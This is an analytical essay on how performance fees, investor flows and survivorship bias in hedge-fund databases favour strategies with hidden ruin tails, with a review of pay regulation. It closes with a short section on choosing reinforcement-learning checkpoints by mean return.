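A call option pays its holder the amount by which an asset's price exceeds a fixed strike price, and nothing if the price is lower. The 20% fee works the same way. If a fund starts the year with $100 million, the manager receives a fifth of anything above $100 million at the end, so he in effect holds a call option on a fifth of the fund. An option is worth more when the asset's price can move further, because the holder benefits from larger gains and doesn't pay for larger losses. Unlike most option holders, a fund manager can raise the value of his option by making the asset riskier.

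Suppose riskless investments pay nothing and an unskilled manager runs a $100 million fund. Each year he sells, for a fair price of $10 million, a promise to pay $110 million if an event with a 1-in-11 chance occurs. The fund gains 10% unless the event occurs, in which case it pays out everything it has. Its expected value at the end of the year is 10/11 × $110 million, or $100 million, so the investors' expected gain is zero. The fund has a 62% chance (10/11 to the fifth power) of surviving five years, and its record will then show a 10% gain every year.

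The table compares this gambler with a skilled manager who earns 10% a year without risk and an unskilled one who holds cash. In this comparison, investors withdraw the profits every year and pay the fees separately, the 2% at the start of each year and the 20% at the end.

| Expected total over five years | Skilled manager | Gambler | Cash holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management fees | $10.0 million | $8.3 million | $10.0 million |
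| Performance fees | $10.0 million | $7.6 million | $0 |
| Investors' gain before fees | $50.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| Investors' gain after fees | $30.0 million | −$15.9 million | −$10.0 million |

The gambler expects to collect about 80% of what the skilled manager earns. He profits from performance fees on average only because he does not share the fund's losses. In any year that the fund is still open, he has a 10/11 chance of earning a $2 million performance fee, worth $1.8 million on average. If he also had to pay 20% of losses, he would have a 1/11 chance of owing $20 million, which would exactly offset the fee on average.

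### Peer comparison and new money

Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly received fixed salaries, and depositors could withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argues that this made bankers extremely conservative. Modern investment managers compete for clients, and their pay depends on their returns. They may receive a share of the gains, and they earn more when their fund grows. Investors in American mutual funds put a lot of money into funds that beat the market but are slower to leave funds that fall behind it, so even a fee based only on assets can reward gains more than it punishes losses.

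Investors also judge managers against others who follow similar strategies. According to Rajan, this encourages managers to take concealed tail risks that are missing from the benchmark. It also encourages them to copy their peers' visible investments, because investors rarely dismiss a manager who loses money along with everyone else. Together, these incentives are dangerous because if many managers buy the same overpriced assets, they make a sudden fall in prices more likely, and each can expect to be excused when it happens.

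Rajan gives the example of American money market funds, which investors treat as almost riskless. Several used risky derivatives to raise their returns and nearly lost their investors' capital in 1994, when the Federal Reserve quickly raised interest rates. Parent companies had to rescue some of the funds.

Low interest rates can strengthen the temptation to take hidden risks. Many hedge funds charge a performance fee on any return above zero, so a manager with $100 million in riskless investments earns a $1 million fee if the investments pay 5%, but only $200,000 if they pay 1%. Rajan expects the managers of young, small funds to take the most risk, because high returns attract new money and these managers have few future fees to lose if the fund collapses.

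### Why pay based only on returns cannot exclude gamblers

No contract based on returns alone can attract skilled managers and keep out all the others. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) prove that managers with no superior information can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can capture a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled managers, even if the contract postpones payment, takes back past bonuses or penalizes poor results.

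The reason is that a gambler can copy a good record, as the Piggyback Fund did. The gambler in the example has a 62% chance of matching the skilled manager's five-year record. As long as the gamble succeeds, the two records are identical, so any contract based only on returns must pay both managers the same.

Postponing the bonuses helps a little. Suppose the investors hold back all performance fees until the end of the fifth year and cancel them if the fund has failed. The skilled manager still receives $10 million. The gambler has a 62% chance of receiving $10 million, so his expected performance pay falls from $7.6 million to $6.2 million. A clawback that recovers all past bonuses after a failure has the same effect if he has not spent the money.

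In this example, a penalty of $16.4 million would reduce the gambler's expected performance pay to zero, because a 38% chance of losing $16.4 million cancels out a 62% chance of gaining $10 million. But a manager whose fund has collapsed may be unable to pay, so the investors would need a deposit in advance, kept in riskless assets. A skilled manager could have invested that $16.4 million himself at 10% a year and made $10 million, which is exactly his bonus. A penalty just large enough to deter the gambler therefore leaves the skilled manager with no reason to accept the contract.

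This calculation assumes that both managers care only about expected income and that the skilled one can earn 10% on any amount of his own money. The deposit costs him less if he would have kept some of his savings in safe assets anyway, or if his strategy works only for small sums. Penalties may therefore be more useful in practice than in the example.

Foster and Young note that some performance measures cannot be gamed in this way. One reason pay schemes differ is that a manager can lose only what he owns, while a score such as the manipulation-proof measure can fall without limit after a ruinous loss.

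### Gambling for a reputation

A manager may want a hidden tail even without a performance fee, as in Malliaris and Yan's model. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) study a manager who can secretly take any gamble with an expected gain of zero. Neither she nor her investors know at first how skilled she is, and both learn this from her returns. Good returns bring in more money, and she can set her fees high enough to keep all the value she adds.

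Gambling is most tempting under three conditions:

1. Skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take, so investors treat a good record as strong evidence of skill.
2. A skilled manager can handle a large fund without losing much of her advantage, so a better reputation brings in much more income.
3. The manager is impatient, because gambling can improve her reputation only temporarily.

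Makarov and Plantin predict that "fallen stars", managers who looked very promising but then had disappointing returns, are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version of their model, the manager can choose any pattern of gains and losses, and her best choice is a hidden tail. She sells insurance against a disaster and adds random variation to the premiums so that investors cannot tell what she is doing.

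Hedge funds often use a *high-water mark*, under which the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund exceeds its previous highest value. Makarov and Plantin find that such a contract doesn't encourage gambling if the fund's size doesn't depend on its results, but generally fails to prevent gambling once investors can move their money in response to returns.

*Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* proposes a long-term contract that postpones pay and adjusts the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. The promised amount also changes so that it is never less than she could earn elsewhere, which gives her no reason to renegotiate. The contract works because gambling influences investors' beliefs less as they learn her true skill. An earlier draft proposed different contracts, in which a manager who turns out to be highly skilled leaves some of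 her future excess returns to investors, or investors overpay one who turns out to be unskilled. Both make a good reputation less valuable relative to a bad one.

This is consistent with Foster and Young's result. Their unskilled managers can set out to collect fees meant for others, while the manager in this model doesn't know her own skill at the start and only needs a reason not to gamble. The contract also depends on investors eventually learning the truth. That may be realistic for a gamble that fails once every few years, but by the previous calculations, ruling out a 5% yearly risk takes 58 years without a failure, which is longer than most careers.

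### The case against blaming option-like pay

Jennifer Carpenter in 2000 and Stephen Ross in 2004 showed that whether option-like pay makes managers take more risk depends on their attitude to risk. An option's value rises with volatility, but the option also ties a large part of the manager's income to the fund, so a cautious manager may make the fund safer.

For example, a manager with a 20% performance fee on $100 million might choose between a certain gain of 5% and an even chance of 0% or 10%. Both give him an expected fee of $1 million, so if he dislikes risk at all, he will prefer the certain gain. But risk aversion is less likely to deter him from a strategy with a hidden ruin tail. Strategy B offers him a 95% chance of $1.6 million and a 5% chance of nothing, compared with a certain $1 million from Strategy A. If he thinks only about this year's pay, he has to be very averse to risk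 to turn B down.

Future fees provide a stronger restraint. In the earlier example, the gambler expects to earn more than the cash holder over periods shorter than 17 years. Over longer periods, the cash holder expects to earn more, because the gambler's fund will probably have collapsed and ended his income. A manager with a secure job and a long career ahead therefore has good reason to avoid ruin. But few investors would pay someone 2% a year for 17 years to hold cash, so this restraint works best for managers who can earn a good return honestly.

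Some options may even discourage hidden tails. Carey and Sun (2013), in *Risk Choices and Compensation Design*, model a manager who chooses between an ordinary project and one with a small chance of disaster, and find that options often deter the dangerous project better than shares do. Suppose the ordinary project has an even chance of returning 0% or 12%, and the alternative is Strategy B. A manager paid 20% of all gains on $100 million expects $1.2 million from the ordinary project and $1.52 million from B, so he chooses B. If he is instead paid 60% of gains above 8%, he still expects $1.2 million from the ordinary project but gets nothing from B, which never earns more than 8%.

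This works only if the ordinary project is more likely than the dangerous one to produce very good results. A manager who can design his own gamble could choose one with a higher return when it succeeds. A fair gamble that returns 12% with a probability of 89% and otherwise loses everything would pay him $2.1 million on average under the second contract. Carey and Sun also find that small changes in the projects can completely change which contract is best, and they doubt that company boards know enough to choose the right one.

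They point out that large financial firms paid their executives much more in shares than in options before the 2008 crisis, so options can't fully explain the risks those firms took. However, a share also limits its holder's exposure to ruin, because its value can't fall below zero, and in their model the manager always receives a minimum salary.

Real pay contracts provide some encouraging evidence. In *Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance*, Ma, Tang and Gomez (2016) collected the pay arrangements of managers at more than 3,400 American mutual funds from 2006 to 2011. About 79% of the funds explicitly tied bonuses to investment performance, measured over periods from three months to ten years and averaging three years. These funds later earned about 0.86 percentage points a year more than the others, before fees and after adjusting for common sources of risk.

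Evaluation periods that were 1.2 years longer went with a further improvement of about 0.36 points a year across all types of fund. Managers with performance-based pay also did less *risk-shifting* (changing a fund's level of risk during the year), and those with longer evaluation periods did the least. Ma and colleagues found similar results among managers with short and long tenure, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because successful managers keep their jobs longer.

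These are correlations, and companies that choose longer evaluation periods may differ in other ways. The study also measured ordinary returns and changes in risk, so it cannot show how many funds had hidden ruin tails. A fund that collects a tail premium would appear to perform better until the loss occurs. But the sample includes the 2008 crisis, which would have exposed many such strategies. The results still count against the view that bonuses always make managers reckless.

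### Own money, lock-ups and disclosure

*Co-investment* means that the manager puts his own money into the fund. Rajan describes it as the usual way for investors to make managers think further ahead, and he prefers it to more intrusive regulation. How well it works depends on the size of the stake and the manager's attitude to risk. With $100 million of other people's money, the manager's expected performance fees are $520,000 a year higher in B than in A. His own money earns 2.4 percentage points less on average in B, so if he cares only about expected income in the current year, he needs to invest about $22 million of his own before A becomes the better choice.

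Co-investment does not deter a risk-neutral manager from a fair gamble, because the gamble leaves the expected value of his own stake unchanged. It is much more effective with a manager who knows about the risk, dislikes it and has most of his savings in the fund.

*Lock-ups* stop investors from withdrawing their money for an agreed period. *Hedge funds, long-term opportunities, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) explains why honest managers might want them. In their model, skilled managers can make a trade that loses a little in normal times and gains a lot in a crash. Unskilled managers unknowingly do the reverse and mistake the premium they collect for skill. The skilled manager's trade is better in the long term, but her returns are lower until the crash, and investors may leave because they think she is unskilled.

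Skilled managers therefore reduce the trade to protect their short-term results. Investors expect this and give short-term results even more weight, which increases the pressure. A lock-up gives skilled managers more time, but it can also trap investors with an unskilled manager. Linnainmaa and Moreira fitted the model to hedge fund data and found that managers of new funds still gave up an average of 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year, even with the best lock-up period. The figure fell to 0.8 points for funds that survived their first year. Lock-ups can make hidden tails less attractive to skilled managers, but they do not help investors detect them.

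Disclosing a fund's positions can help investors detect hidden ruin. Foster and Young's result does not rule this out, because positions provide information that returns do not. An investor who saw the gambler's promise to pay $110 million would not need to wait for the loss. Rajan warns that disclosure is useful when positions are simple and stable, but less so when they are complex and change often. Lo gives an example of this problem, in which a fund reproduces the risk of selling puts by trading ordinary shares. Frequent disclosure can also reveal a good strategy to competitors.

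### Deferral and clawback rules

Regulators mostly rely on three tools. *Deferral* postpones part of a bonus, *malus* lets the employer cancel deferred pay before the employee receives it, and *clawback* makes the employee return pay already received. Chondrogiannis, Freeman and Vivian (2023), in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps?*, tested clawback in simulations based on American share prices from 1980 to 2016. They found that a manager with a performance bonus may prefer a portfolio that ignores the risk of sudden price falls, especially if he expects to stay only a few years. Allowing investors to take back past fees after very poor results largely removed this conflict of interest. However, the falls in the model averaged about 3% and occurred more than once a year, so the simulations provide little evidence about rare ruin.

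The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets the rules for banks in Britain. Its *Remuneration Reform* (2025) shortened the minimum bonus deferral period to four years for all staff whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risk. Some senior managers previously had to wait seven years. Banks must generally defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, but can now release the deferred part gradually from the first year. Larger banks must also have malus and clawback arrangements, and the PRA expects them to consider using these after misconduct, serious errors, a sharp fall in performance or a failure of risk management, even if the failure caused no loss.

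The PRA justified the four-year period partly by its finding that 70% of adverse outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. Such figures can include only problems that have already come to light, so they probably underestimate how long the slowest ones take to emerge.

Deferral on this scale only slightly reduces the bonus a trader can expect from a strategy with a rare ruin tail. Suppose a trader follows Strategy B and is awarded a £500,000 bonus, with 60% paid in cash immediately and 10% at the end of each of the next four years. Even if ruin would cancel any remaining payments, the trader would receive about 95% of the bonus on average. Clawback could recover more, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British fund managers, notes that firms use it relatively rarely.

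The FCA's *Remuneration* (2026) proposes to relax the pay rules for fund managers and investment firms. Under its preferred option, each firm's management would decide whether and for how long to defer bonuses, and malus and clawback would become optional. The FCA accepts that this may weaken the link between short-term incentives and long-term outcomes at some firms, but considers the risk manageable because of its other rules on conduct and accountability. Firms would save an estimated £35.5 million a year once all the changes have taken effect, but only about £700,000 of that would come from relaxing the rules on deferral, malus and clawback. The estimate leaves out possible benefits such as easier recruitment. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the FCA expects to publish final rules in early 2027, so the existing rules still apply.

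The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, as amended in 2019, requires banks to defer at least 40% of bonuses for four to five years, and at least 60% of particularly large ones. The EU's directive on alternative investment fund managers, which covers hedge funds, sets the same percentages but generally for three to five years. Both also provide for reducing bonuses before they are paid (malus) and recovering them afterward (clawback).

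The United States has no comparable rule in force. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, required six agencies to jointly restrict pay that encourages excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Three of them revived a 2016 proposal in May 2024, and the NCUA (2024), which supervises credit unions, was expected to follow. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never joined, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its support in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported that the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda. The GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, has urged all six agencies to finish the rule, but Federal Reserve officials had no progress to report in March 2026.

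Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, American stock exchanges require listed companies to have a policy for clawing back bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors. An executive whose company correctly reported years of gains from a strategy like B, and then lost everything, could keep the bonuses.

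## What do the records of real funds show, and what do they leave out?

Many managers have reason to take hidden risks. To find out how common such risks are, researchers have studied the monthly returns of thousands of hedge funds. Many funds, especially those that invest in shares, have lost money in crashes much as an insurer does in a disaster. The returns are less informative about ruin, because reporting is voluntary and a collapsing fund may stop reporting before its worst month.

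### Returns that resemble put selling

Funds that sell puts gain little when the market rises and lose heavily when it crashes. Standard benchmarks miss this pattern because they assume that a fund responds equally to rises and falls. In *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, Agarwal and Naik (2004) added option strategies to these benchmarks and found that the payoffs of many share-based hedge fund strategies resemble those from selling puts on the market index. They then used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, to measure how much methods based only on mean and variance understate this risk.

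A put-like payoff also makes a manager look skilled. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) relates each fund's return to the market's return and to the square of the market's return. A negative coefficient on the square means the fund does worse in large market moves than its ordinary sensitivity to the market implies. Funds with a negative coefficient had an average measured alpha of 0.60% to 0.95% a month, while those with a positive coefficient had between −0.40% and −0.27%. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because errors in estimating alpha and the coefficient tend to offset each other.

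Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, tried to reproduce the returns of hedge fund indexes by selling puts. Each month from January 1996 to December 2010, their hypothetical investor sells a put on the S&P 500, keeps his capital in riskless investments and buys the put back a month later. On 31 January 1996, for example, the index stands at 636, and he sells a put with a strike price of 610 for $2.375, against capital of about $302. A month later he buys it back for $1.875. His profit of 50 cents and interest of about $1.32 give him a return of 0.6%.

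Jurek and Stafford tried four versions, with strike prices that were on average 4% to 13% below the index. They set the leverage of each so that its average return matched that of a broad hedge fund index before fees. The averages therefore match by construction, and the evidence of resemblance comes from the timing of gains and losses. All four versions reproduced the hedge fund index's losses in 1998 and 2008, its flat years after the internet bubble and its gains in booms.

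Conventional benchmarks followed the hedge funds' quarterly ups and downs more closely than the put strategies did, but explained at most a third of the funds' return above the riskless rate, leaving 7 to 10 percentage points a year as apparent alpha. The put strategies missed some of the variation between 2002 and 2007, and adding them to the conventional benchmarks did not reliably improve the fit.

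A good match is weak evidence about the risk of ruin. The version with a strike price 4% below the index has leverage of 1.7 and loses all its capital only if the index falls by about 60% before the option expires. The version with a strike price 13% below has leverage of 3.6, and a fall of about 37% is enough. Yet both versions' histories look almost the same as the hedge fund index's. Lo's simulated put-selling fund had leverage of about seven, by Jurek and Stafford's estimate, and a fall of about 20% would have ruined it.

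Even the 2008 crisis did not separate the safer versions of put selling from the more dangerous ones. In an earlier draft, Jurek and Stafford (2011) calculated that put sellers with leverage of up to ten would have survived the whole period, as long as they did not have to cover temporary losses.

### Do funds with more tail exposure earn more?

An index averages many funds, so it cannot show whether the most exposed ones earn the most. *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns* (Jiang and Kelly, 2012) compares 6,252 individual funds from 1994 to 2009, including funds that had stopped reporting. It measures crash risk in the whole market each month by calculating how far the most extreme daily price falls among all American stocks typically went beyond a threshold.

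When this measure rose by one standard deviation, hedge funds as a group lost value at a rate of 2.88% a year, after adjustment for standard benchmarks. The 20% of funds hurt most by such rises earned on average about 6 percentage points a year more than the 20% hurt least.

Exposure also seems to persist. In Jiang and Kelly's estimates, each percentage point that a fund lost in the 1998 crisis predicts a further loss of 0.56 points in 2007–2008. This comparison can include only funds that survived 1998, so it cannot measure the exposure of funds that crisis destroyed.

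Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, studied 6,281 share-based funds from 1996 to 2012. They scored each fund on its latest 24 months of returns:

tail risk = tail sensitivity × |CVaR of the fund| / |CVaR of the market|.

Tail sensitivity is the share of the market's two worst months that were also among the fund's two worst. The fund's score is this share multiplied by the ratio of its average loss in its two worst months to the market's average loss in its own two worst. From January 2007 to December 2008, the market's worst months were September and October 2008, when it lost 9.24% and 17.23%, an average of 13.2%. A fund with the same two worst months and an average loss of 20% would score 1 × 20/13.2, or about 1.5. If only one of the months coincided and the fund's average loss was still 20%, it would score half as much.

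The premium was concentrated among the riskiest funds. Agarwal and colleagues put funds with a score of zero in one group and divided the rest into five groups by score. In the following month, the funds with a score of zero earned an average of 0.49% above the riskless rate, the lower four groups earned between 0.40% and 0.61%, and the top group earned 1.17%. After adjustment for standard benchmarks, the gap between the top group and the funds with a score of zero was 0.39% a month, or 4.68% a year.

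Agarwal and colleagues also matched the returns of 793 hedge fund firms with the holdings reports that American institutions must file every quarter if they manage more than $100 million in listed securities. Firms that owned crash-prone shares had higher tail-risk scores, especially if they used leverage. Firms that owned puts on more stocks generally had lower scores.

But the reports cover only securities and options that a firm owns, so a manager who sells puts does not have to list them. The return-based score also misses some tail risks. A fund that gains steadily until it collapses will usually score close to zero, because its worst months coincide with the market's only by chance. The two studies are therefore good evidence of tail risks that have already caused some losses, but not of how many funds have a hidden ruin tail.

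### Does investors' money follow the premium?

The higher returns of exposed funds matter for selection only if investors act on them. *Gambling for Dollars* (Bernhardt and Nosal, 2013) notes that money flows disproportionately into funds that have done well, and models how managers respond. Investors in the model cannot observe a manager's ability or strategy, so they stay in a fund only if its return exceeds a cutoff. Able managers have no need to gamble, but less able ones choose the strategy most likely to reach the cutoff, even though it brings a disastrous loss if it fails.

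Suppose a manager can turn $1 into $1.02 on average, but needs to reach $1.06 to keep his investors. He can reach it with a probability of 1.02/1.06, or 96%, if he loses everything in the other 4% of cases. Bernhardt and Nosal suggest that managers used mortgage-backed securities this way before the financial crisis. The securities paid a little more than the market unless something like a nationwide fall in house prices occurred.

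Investors look at more than raw returns. *Alpha or beta in the eye of the beholder* finds that money flows into hedge funds follow alpha from the capital asset pricing model (CAPM) more closely than alphas from more elaborate models. The CAPM, the simplest standard benchmark, adjusts a fund's return only for its beta. This leaves out most of a put seller's tail risk, so his premium looks like skill. Jurek and Stafford's 2011 draft likewise concludes from theory that investors who rely on conventional measures will be drawn to strategies that disappoint them in a crash.

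Money therefore probably flows toward put-like payoffs, but this does not prove that investors ignore skewness. A direct test would compare flows into funds with the same CAPM alpha but different skewness. Some investors may even want the exposure. Premia Capital (2003) describes an argument by Arjen Siegmann and Andre Lucas that steady income with a risk of large losses is the best choice for loss-averse investors who have no surplus.

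### What happens when dead funds disappear

Deleting dead funds from the records raises the average return. In 1992 Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed that it can also create *performance persistence* in the remaining data, in which past winners keep winning, even if no manager has any skill.

Suppose all funds have a true mean return of zero. Half are steady, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 15. A database deletes every fund that loses more than 10% in a year. This removes few of the steady funds' results but a quarter of the volatile funds', so the remaining results average 0.3% a year for steady funds and 6.4% for volatile ones.

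Among funds that survive two years, those that gained more than 10% in the first year average 5.8% in the second, and about nine in ten of them are volatile. Those with a first-year result between −5% and 10% average only 1.9% in the second year and are mostly steady. Someone who looked only at the surviving funds would conclude that good managers tend to stay good.

Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated the original simulation with 600 funds of equal skill. Each year they removed the worst 10%, which left 393 after four years. When they divided the survivors into just two groups, past winners again beat past losers.

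With eight groups, the pattern was J-shaped, because the worst performers later did better than those just above them. The example above has the same shape. Funds that lost between 5% and 10% in the first year average 2.7% in the second, because very poor results also tend to come from volatile funds. In real mutual fund data, however, later performance rose almost steadily with earlier performance. Hendricks and colleagues took this as evidence that some short-term persistence is genuine.

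How funds drop out of the data also matters. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship bias and attrition effects in measures of performance persistence*, found that if survival depends on several years of results, the bias creates false reversals instead, because a fund with a bad first year needs a good second year to stay in the data. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) reports evidence of such a multiyear rule among American mutual funds. The bias in their average annual return grew from 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples to 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

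If a failing fund loses everything, the bias is large from the first year. The table shows what different databases would report about 100 funds that all follow Strategy B for up to five years and fail independently.

| What the database keeps | Years of returns | Average annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | 452 | 2.6% |
| Dead funds, but not their final year | 430 | 8.0% |
| Surviving funds only | 387 | 8.0% |

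Adding the dead funds back doesn't correct the average if their final results are missing. About 23 of the 452 results are total losses, and leaving them out raises the average from 2.6% to 8%. The final results also have to be accurate. If the database recorded each total loss as a 50% loss, the average would be 5.1%, slightly above Strategy A's.

Even with complete data, averaging each fund separately and then averaging those figures can be misleading. This method would give −3.6%, because it would count a fund that collapsed in its first year as much as one that lasted five years.

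Missing results distort the records of ordinary funds less. Suppose these funds' returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the worst 10% of results are missing. The remaining results average about 7%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and almost a quarter of them are still losses, so an investor could see that these funds are risky. For Strategy B, the missing 5% of results contain all the losses and all the variation.

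### Backfill, voluntary reporting and missing final returns

Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases. *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* (Liang, 2000) notes that studies of different databases have found different survivorship biases. At the end of 2011, 1,419 funds were reporting to the Lipper TASS database and 3,502 had stopped, according to *Rooting Out Biases in Hedge-Fund Data* (2012), by the asset manager AllianceBernstein. The firm adjusted its figures for survivorship and backfill but could not correct for final results that funds never reported.

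*Backfill* occurs when a fund joins a database and adds its earlier returns. Funds usually join after a good start, so these returns are better than those of new funds in general. A ruin-prone fund that fails before joining never appears, even in a database that keeps the records of every fund that leaves.

Jurek and Stafford cite estimates of both biases by Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarizes later estimates by Dieter Kaiser and Florian Haberfelner, including one for *liquidation bias*, which arises because failing funds stop reporting some time before they close. In *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, the asset manager Dimensional gives an estimate for American mutual funds that runs to 2020.

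| Bias | Period | Overstatement, percentage points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivorship, hedge funds | 1996–2003 | 4.4 | Malkiel and Saha |
| Survivorship, hedge funds | 2002–2010 | 2.8 | LeCompte |
| Survivorship, mutual funds (median alpha) | 1991–2020 | 0.6 | Dimensional |
| Backfill, hedge funds | 1994–2003 | 7.3 | Malkiel and Saha |
| Backfill, hedge funds | 2002–2010 | 0.7 | LeCompte |
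| Liquidation, hedge funds | 2002–2010 | 2.3 on average, up to 11 in crises | LeCompte |

The two backfill estimates differ by a factor of ten, so no single correction suits every study. Survivorship bias can also be mistaken for ordinary backfill. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that TASS had merged with another database and added only funds still alive at the end of March 1999. Such funds probably made up 60% of the additions over the next two and a half years, and they inflated returns by more than 5 percentage points a year.

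Researchers often try to remove backfill by dropping the first year or so of each fund's returns. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, found that this reduces the share of backfilled returns by only 25%. The published version (2019) recommends dropping all returns from before a fund joined the database, but most databases do not give the joining date. This problem affects both studies of individual funds above, since Jiang and Kelly dropped the first 18 months and Agarwal and colleagues the first 12. Agarwal and colleagues did get similar results when they used only returns from after the joining date for some of the TASS funds.

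Missing final returns are harder to replace. The database provider NilssonHedge says in *Database Biases* that it rarely knows the final return of a fund that closes, and that managers may not report bad results from a fund's last months. Agarwal and colleagues checked that their result held when they accounted for the returns of funds that left the database.

A rough calculation also suggests that missing losses are unlikely to explain the whole premium. To cancel the 4.68 points a year, about 4% of the funds in the riskiest group would have to lose everything each year without the loss being recorded, or about 7% would have to lose half their capital that way, with no such losses among the safest funds. That many unrecorded losses could occur in a crisis but probably not year after year, though even a few would noticeably reduce the premium.

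Not every gap in the data hides failure. Swedroe (2015), in *Revisionary Hedge Fund History*, points out that some successful funds stay out of databases because they are closed to new investors and have no need to advertise. (He also warns that funds routinely revise returns they have already reported, usually to investors' disadvantage.)

*The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger (and has Performed Better) Than You Think* (Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues, 2020) combines several commercial databases with data that American regulators collect from large funds. It estimates that hedge funds worldwide managed at least $5.0 trillion in 2016, compared with earlier estimates of $2.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion. The industry as a whole may also have performed better than the public databases suggest, but a good industry average can still hide many funds that are likely to collapse.

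### Premium, skill, incentive or selection?

Selling crash insurance can be an honest business. The asset manager Neuberger Berman openly offers put selling and compares it to insurance in *Uncovering the Equity Index PutWrite Strategy*. Since 2007 the Chicago Board Options Exchange has published an index of a strategy that sells S&P 500 puts and holds enough collateral to cover them. This strategy has negative skew but hardly any ruin tail, because it would lose everything only if the S&P 500 fell to zero.

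Jurek and Stafford interpret their results mainly as evidence about risk and price. They estimate that an endowment with a large share of its money in hedge funds should demand a return of 6.9% to 8.7% a year for the crash risk, compared with about 3% according to the CAPM. After fees, such investors earned 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points a year less than they should have demanded, though the shortfall is not statistically reliable. The simple put strategies returned 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year more than hedge funds did after fees, so investors could have taken a similar risk at a much lower cost.

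Investors may not have known what they were buying. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2005), in *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, think that few investors would pay hedge fund fees for plain put selling, but that secrecy makes the strategy hard to recognize.

Some managers exposed to tail risk also have skill. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what the funds' tail risk would have been in October 2008 if they had kept the shares they held before the crisis. Their actual tail risk was significantly lower. Managers had sold crash-prone shares and bought more puts in time. But managers don't choose all of their tail risk. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, tail risk rose more at funds that used it as their prime broker (the bank that lends to a fund and handles its trades) than at other funds.

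Other findings suggest that incentives matter. Agarwal and colleagues found more tail risk in funds whose managers gain more from a rise in the fund's value, and in funds that had recently done badly. Jiang and Kelly found more of it in funds whose managers had not invested their own money. The evidence on leverage is mixed, since Agarwal and colleagues found more tail risk in funds that use it and Jiang and Kelly found more in funds that do not.

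Jiang and Kelly also found more exposure in young funds, which they attribute to the need to build a record quickly. But attrition alone would produce the same pattern. If 10% of new funds have a 5% yearly chance of ruin and the others never fail, only about 6% of the funds still operating after ten years are ruin-prone, even if no manager changes strategy.

Put-like returns therefore do not prove that selection caused them. To separate selection from incentives, researchers would have to follow both the funds' exposures and the money invested in them. Let *w* be a fund's share of all hedge fund money and *x* its tail exposure. The change in the industry's average exposure between two dates is exactly

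Σ *w*Δ*x* + Σ *x*′Δ*w*,

where Δ means the change and *x*′ is the exposure at the later date. The first sum captures managers who change their strategies, and the second captures money that moves between funds.

For example, suppose half the money is in funds with an exposure of 0.2 and half is in funds with an exposure of 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If the riskier funds' share grows to 70% and no fund changes its strategy, the average rises to 0.62 through selection alone. The average would also rise to 0.62 if each group kept its share of the money and the safer funds raised their exposure to 0.44. Researchers would still need to separate new investment from growth through returns, and to include funds that open or close.

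If incentives are the main cause, a fund's exposure should rise after a change in its fee contract or a bad year, compared with similar funds that had neither. If selection is the main cause, each fund's exposure should stay roughly constant while the exposed funds attract more money in long calm periods.

An ordinary risk premium could also attract money, so inflows alone don't show whether investors understand what they are buying. To test this, researchers could show some investors a fund's estimated crash losses and see whether they withdraw more money than investors who saw only its returns. Those who knowingly accept the risk for the premium would have no reason to withdraw.

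## Does picking seeds and checkpoints by mean return have the same fault?

Incentives and selection are hard to separate in fund data. Trained policies are a simpler case because they have no fee or career incentives. If risky policies rank highest, either training produced many of them or the selection method favoured them. Researchers can also run a policy thousands of times in a simulator, which they can't do with a fund. Their experiments show that mean return is a poor way to distinguish fragile policies from stable ones. It is still unclear whether selecting on mean return favours the fragile ones.

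### How developers choose a trained policy

Training produces a long sequence of policies, and performance along the way falls as well as rises. Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed open-source software libraries for reinforcement learning and found three rules for deciding which policy the user receives:

- *Last policy.* The library returns the policy that training ended with. This is the default in Stable-Baselines3.
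- *Best on training data.* The library averages the returns of the most recent training episodes and keeps the policy that was current when this average peaked. Sample Factory and RL Games work this way.
- *Best on validation episodes.* At intervals, the library runs the current policy on separate episodes and keeps the one with the highest average. Stable-Baselines3 offers this as an option, with five episodes per test by default.

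The training and validation rules both rank policies by the observed mean

*f̃*(*π*; *D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *r*(*τ*),

where *π* is the policy, *D* the set of episodes, |*D*| their number and *r*(*τ*) the return of episode *τ*.

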